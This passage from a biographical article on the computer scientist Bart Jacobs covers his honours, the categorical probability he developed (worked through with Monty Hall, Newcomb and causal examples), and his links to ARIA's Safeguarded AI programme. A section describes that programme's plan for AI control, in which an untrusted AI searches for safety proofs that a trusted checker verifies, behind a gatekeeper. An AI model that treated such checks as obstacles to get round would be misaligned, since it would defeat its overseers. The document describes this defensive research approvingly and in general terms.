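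PubHubs is now working software, but it has remained small. Ypsilon, an organisation in the care sector, ran a pilot, according to Civic Interaction Design's *Why community platform PubHubs might be the ticket for your organisation*. Civic Interaction Design's *What if social media were not commercially driven but had public values* reports that municipalities liked the concept but wanted clearer examples of its use, and that the designers still had to balance privacy with ease of use. Their next step was to develop prototypes with public institutions. In May 2025, PubHubs, PublicSpaces and the Civic Interaction Design Research Group published *Roadmap Civic Social Media* (2025), a plan for a wider group of such platforms. PubHubs faces the same kind of difficulty as Yivi, and it is probably worse for PubHubs because people join a social network to find others who are already there.

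### Honours and criticism

In 2012 Jacobs became an Officer of the Order of Orange-Nassau for his work on security, and Academia Europaea elected him a member. He is also a member of KNAW, the Dutch academy that funded his research around 2000, and has won the Brouwer and Huibregtsen prizes for the social impact of his work.

Jacobs received €2.5 million with the 2021 Stevin Prize. The research council NWO awards the prize for research that has proved important to society, and ranks it with the Spinoza Prize as the highest award in Dutch science. The jury called Jacobs a completely independent thinker whose innovative research had affected society for decades. It praised him for speaking plainly about any threat to digital privacy, and described him as an authority among colleagues and a coach to young researchers. His university gave the example of PSD2, a European directive that opened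 bank account data to other companies with the customer's consent. Jacobs called it "a European strategic blunder", and his criticism led to a hearing in the Dutch parliament and, the university says, radically changed the debate.

Not everyone in Vox's profile of the prizewinner admired this directness. One anonymous colleague described Jacobs as very sure of himself, fond of being the centre of attention as the best in his field, and not open enough to other people's ideas. Bibi van den Berg, a professor of cybersecurity governance in Leiden, had also noticed that he gets impatient when people digress, but found it helpful that he could bring a discussion back to its subject in a few sentences.

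## Probability, formal reasoning and the link to Safeguarded AI

In May 2013, a month before the Volkswagen injunction, Jacobs returned to theory with a five-year project. The European Research Council (ERC) funded it with an Advanced Grant, its award for established researchers, which Radboud University lists among his distinctions. The grant for the project, titled *Quantum Computation, Logic, and Security*, ran until 30 April 2018, according to a record at GSI, a German research centre. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the aim was to use category theory to clarify how quantum computation differs from ordinary computation with chance, and so give computer scientists logics they could use, above all in computer security, before large quantum computers arrived.

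A coin is as random after a second flip as after the first, but a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can behave differently. One standard operation takes a qubit from 0 to a state in which a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying the operation again, without measuring the qubit in between, returns it to 0 with certainty. Quantum theory assigns a number to each route to an outcome, and these numbers, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so the two routes to 1 cancel out.

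By the end of the grant, the group was also working on ordinary probability. In April 2018 it announced on its website *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* (2018), an introduction that Jacobs wrote with Fabio Zanasi of University College London.

### Probability in boxes and wires

Jacobs and Zanasi start from channels. A channel is like a function, except that it gives a probability for each possible output instead of a single output. Suppose that traffic is heavy on 60% of rainy days and light on the rest, and that a bus is late 50% of the time in heavy traffic and 10% of the time in light traffic. One channel leads from weather to traffic and another from traffic to the bus. Composing them gives the probability that the bus is late on a rainy day: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Channels compose just as functions do, so they form a category. Categorical probability is probability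 theory built from such composable maps.

A string diagram is a picture of the calculation. Each channel is a box and each variable is a wire, so the traffic wire runs from the first box to the second. A wire can split, which copies its value, or stop, which discards it. Mathematicians can prove that two calculations agree by using fixed rules to redraw one diagram as the other.

The rules have to treat copying with care. If someone flips a coin and copies the result, the two copies always agree, whereas two separate flips disagree half the time. A box followed by a split therefore differs from a split followed by two boxes, unless the box involves no chance. (In quantum theory the restriction is stricter, because no operation can copy an unknown qubit.)

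### The Monty Hall problem

The bus example goes from cause to effect. Reasoning backwards from evidence requires conditioning, which means updating a probability distribution on the evidence and rescaling the result so that it adds up to one. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) propose a pen-and-paper notation for this in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*. It has one kind of statement for drawing a random value, one for observing a fact and one for returning the answer.

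Their first example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, with equal probability, and there are goats behind the other two. The player chooses the middle door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door that hides a goat, choosing at random if both remaining doors do. He opens the left door and offers the player the chance to switch to the right one. Before he opens it, there are four possible cases:

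| Car | Host opens | Weight before | Weight after the left door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 1/3 | 0 |
| Middle | Left | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Middle | Right | 1/6 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two remaining weights add up to 1/2. Dividing both by 1/2 gives a probability of 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the right one, so the player should switch. The host has a choice only if the car is in the middle, so he is less likely to open the left door in that case.

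In a variant by Jeffrey Rosenthal, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks the left door open, revealing no car. The only observation is now that the car is not behind the left door. The middle and right doors each keep a weight of 1/3, so each has a probability of 1/2 and switching makes no difference. Rosenthal suggested that people who rejected the usual answer may have been thinking of this version. Di Lavore and colleagues conclude that "proper formalisation dispels confusion", and it does here because the two versions differ in an identifiable line.

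The claim is weaker for Newcomb's paradox, which they also treat. A being that can predict people's choices offers a player two boxes. The first contains $1. The second contains $10 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Di Lavore and colleagues represent the being's predictive ability as an observation that prediction and choice agree, then condition on each choice. Taking only the second box yields $10, and taking both yields $1. If the being is right only 80% of the time, the expected amounts are $8 and $3, and taking only the second box is still better as long as the being is right more than 55% of the time.

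Causal decision theorists object that the money is already in the box, or not, when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields a dollar more. They reject conditioning on one's own choice as a way of deciding, so a calculation that begins with that step cannot answer their objection. The notation does make the disputed assumption easy to find.

### Conditioning in a network

Rescaling can cause errors when a calculation has many parts. In the Monty Hall problem, the host opens the left door with probability 1/2 if the car is in the middle and with certainty if it is on the right. Rescaling both figures to 1 before combining them with the car's position gives the middle and right doors a probability of 1/2 each, which is the common wrong answer. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that it is safe to rescale the running total after every line, but the later steps must keep their original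 weights.

In a string diagram, a shaded box can mark the part that needs rescaling. This notation comes from a 2021 draft of *Structured Probabilistic Reasoning*, a book Jacobs was still preparing in 2025. Researchers had already found rules for moving channels out of a shaded box and for merging nested boxes. In *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) add a rule for removing the box.

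Suppose that 37% of a population smokes, and a doctor learns that a patient is a smoker. The observation leaves a weight of 0.37 on "smoker", and rescaling turns it into 1. Any other percentage above zero would give the same result. So if every outcome has a positive probability, a mathematician can replace the box and the distribution inside it with a plain wire for the evidence. This leaves an ordinary network with the evidence as its input.

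The advantage is that one calculation covers every possible piece of evidence. Jacobs and colleagues try this on part of a well-known Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which) for diagnosing diseases in children. They derive the oxygen level in the lower body from two other findings, one of them carbon dioxide. Their channel gives the answers for all six combinations of findings at once, which match the results of six separate queries in standard software. The answers also show immediately that the carbon dioxide reading makes almost no difference. A hospital could calculate such a channel in advance and look up the answer for each patient.

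### Smoking, tar and cancer

Another example, which Judea Pearl made famous, asks whether smoking causes cancer or whether some genes lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Nobody has measured the genes. The illustrative figures correspond to this population of 1,000 people:

| Group | People | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar in their lungs | 220 | 200 |
| Smokers without tar | 150 | 50 |
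| Non-smokers with tar | 30 | 20 |
| Non-smokers without tar | 600 | 100 |

About 68% of the smokers have cancer, compared with 19% of the non-smokers, but genes could explain part of that gap. To work out what would happen if someone made people smoke, or prevented them from smoking, regardless of their genes, Jacobs and colleagues assume that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that genes do not directly affect tar.

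The first step is the effect of smoking on tar. In the table, 59% of smokers have tar, against 5% of non-smokers. The second is the effect of tar on cancer in a population with the ordinary mix of genes. Among people with tar, 91% of smokers and 67% of non-smokers have cancer. Weighting these figures by the 37% who smoke and the 63% who do not gives a cancer risk of about 76% with tar. The same calculation for people without tar gives about 23%. Together, the two steps give a probability of cancer of 0.5423 if everyone smokes and 0.2535 if nobody does. Smoking still raises the risk of cancer in this example, but by less than the raw comparison suggests.

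Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Zanasi had obtained the same figures in 2021 with a different diagrammatic method. The example therefore checks the new rule but adds no new evidence about smoking. It also shows why the condition on positive probabilities matters. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, the table would contain no smokers without tar, and nobody could separate the effect of tar from that of the genes.

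Jacobs and colleagues also consider what would have happened to a particular person in different circumstances. In an example from the literature on causality, a patient who died without treatment would have had only a 1/46 chance, or about 2%, of surviving with it. For a patient who survived without treatment, the channel gives about an 11% chance of surviving with it, so treatment would have seriously harmed that group.

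All of these examples use discrete probability, in which a variable takes separate values such as "smoker" and "non-smoker". One of the method's assumptions fails for continuous quantities such as temperature, and Jacobs and colleagues say that extending the method to them is not trivial. They have also not automated the redrawing of diagrams. They suggest in one sentence that the technique could become part of explainable AI, which tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular answer, but they do not test it on an AI system. Applying it to a neural network would be a large step, because their networks have a few variables with clear meanings, while a neural network has a huge number of internal values, most of which have no clear meaning.

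### Why Safeguarded AI wanted this mathematics

Jacobs's documented connection with AI safety is through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI and the systems it builds. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work under such guarantees in areas such as power grids. He hoped this would lead to agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the guarantees.

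A guarantee for an AI system that controls a power grid needs a world model, which describes how the grid behaves and how uncertain that behaviour is. It also needs a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout, and a proof that the controller stays within that limit. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, because a small, trusted program checks the result.

Engineers use different mathematical languages for power lines, software and chance events, and a model of a whole power grid has to combine them. The programme therefore asked its theory teams for a common language in which people, and later AI systems, could write models, specifications and proofs. Category theory suits that task because it describes how parts fit together without fixing what the parts are. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* describes one of the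 resulting projects, which ARIA funded from October 2024 to September 2026. The project aimed to study, among other things, how to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour when the exact probability is unknown.

Elena Di Lavore and Mario Román, Jacobs's co-authors on the 2024 paper, belonged to that Oxford team. The paper's acknowledgements list support from Safeguarded AI for the two of them but not for Jacobs. The paper came out in October 2024, the month the Oxford project began, so the three had probably done most of the work by then. It has no other connection to the programme, and its examples are puzzles rather than AI systems.

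Jacobs is also not among the members of the 22 theory teams that ARIA introduces on its page *Safeguarded AI*. Zanasi leads a team working on rules for string diagrams that describe probabilistic processes, a subject very close to his work with Jacobs. Paweł Sobociński, whom Di Lavore and colleagues thank for discussions, leads another team, on diagrams for probabilistic specifications. Jacobs helped to develop mathematics that the programme uses and worked with people it funds, but these links do not make him a member of it.

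### The change of course in 2026

The programme has since changed direction. Its new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved £18 million it had set aside for training specialised AI systems to tools that any capable AI system could use to write and check proofs.

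The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned first to cybersecurity. According to its main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Ammann points out that the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with the software's size, which also confined LOOP to small programs. She expects AI to reduce that effort, and she wants tools that help people scrutinise the specifications and assumptions behind a proof.

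The theory teams continue, and Ammann still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". She wants specifications that can, for example, limit how much an AI system raises the probability of some harm compared with doing nothing. Jacobs and colleagues calculate this kind of counterfactual comparison for the patient. But she also wants to model continuous systems and cases in which nobody can give exact probabilities, and the 2025 paper covers neither. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

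### What Jacobs has said about AI

Jacobs's public remarks on AI come from his campaign against dependence on large technology companies. In May 2023 he told the journalist Tom ter Horst that Dutch universities had rolled over for Big Tech, and ter Horst used the remark as his headline, *De universiteiten in Nederland zijn op de rug gaan liggen* (ter Horst, 2023).

Two years later he helped to start a petition at his own university. Meijer and van Dijck (2025) credit the petition to Jacobs, Hoepman and Sharon in their Utrecht version, *Open letter to the Executive University Board*. *Open letter to the Executive Board of the Radboud University* (2025), dated 10 March, asked the board to make the university independent of Big Tech within three years. It warned that Microsoft could analyse staff documents, and that the American government could force the company to hand over data or cut off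 its services. The only passage on AI complains that Microsoft was "aggressively pushing" its Copilot assistant in Word before the university had decided how it wanted to use generative AI.

The letter attracted 632 signatures. The board replied that month but promised no concrete steps, according to an update on *Open letter to the Executive Board* (2025), a web page with the same text. Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech* reports that the campaign spread to other universities, where thousands of staff signed.

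The objection to Copilot is about who decides how a university uses AI, and is compatible with using AI. A separate letter from June 2025, *Open Letter* (2025), went much further and called for a ban on AI in student assignments. Its named authors include Hoepman but not Jacobs.

Both letters are about privacy, education and corporate power. Jacobs has made no known public statement on a different concern in AI safety, the risk that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems, whoever owns them.
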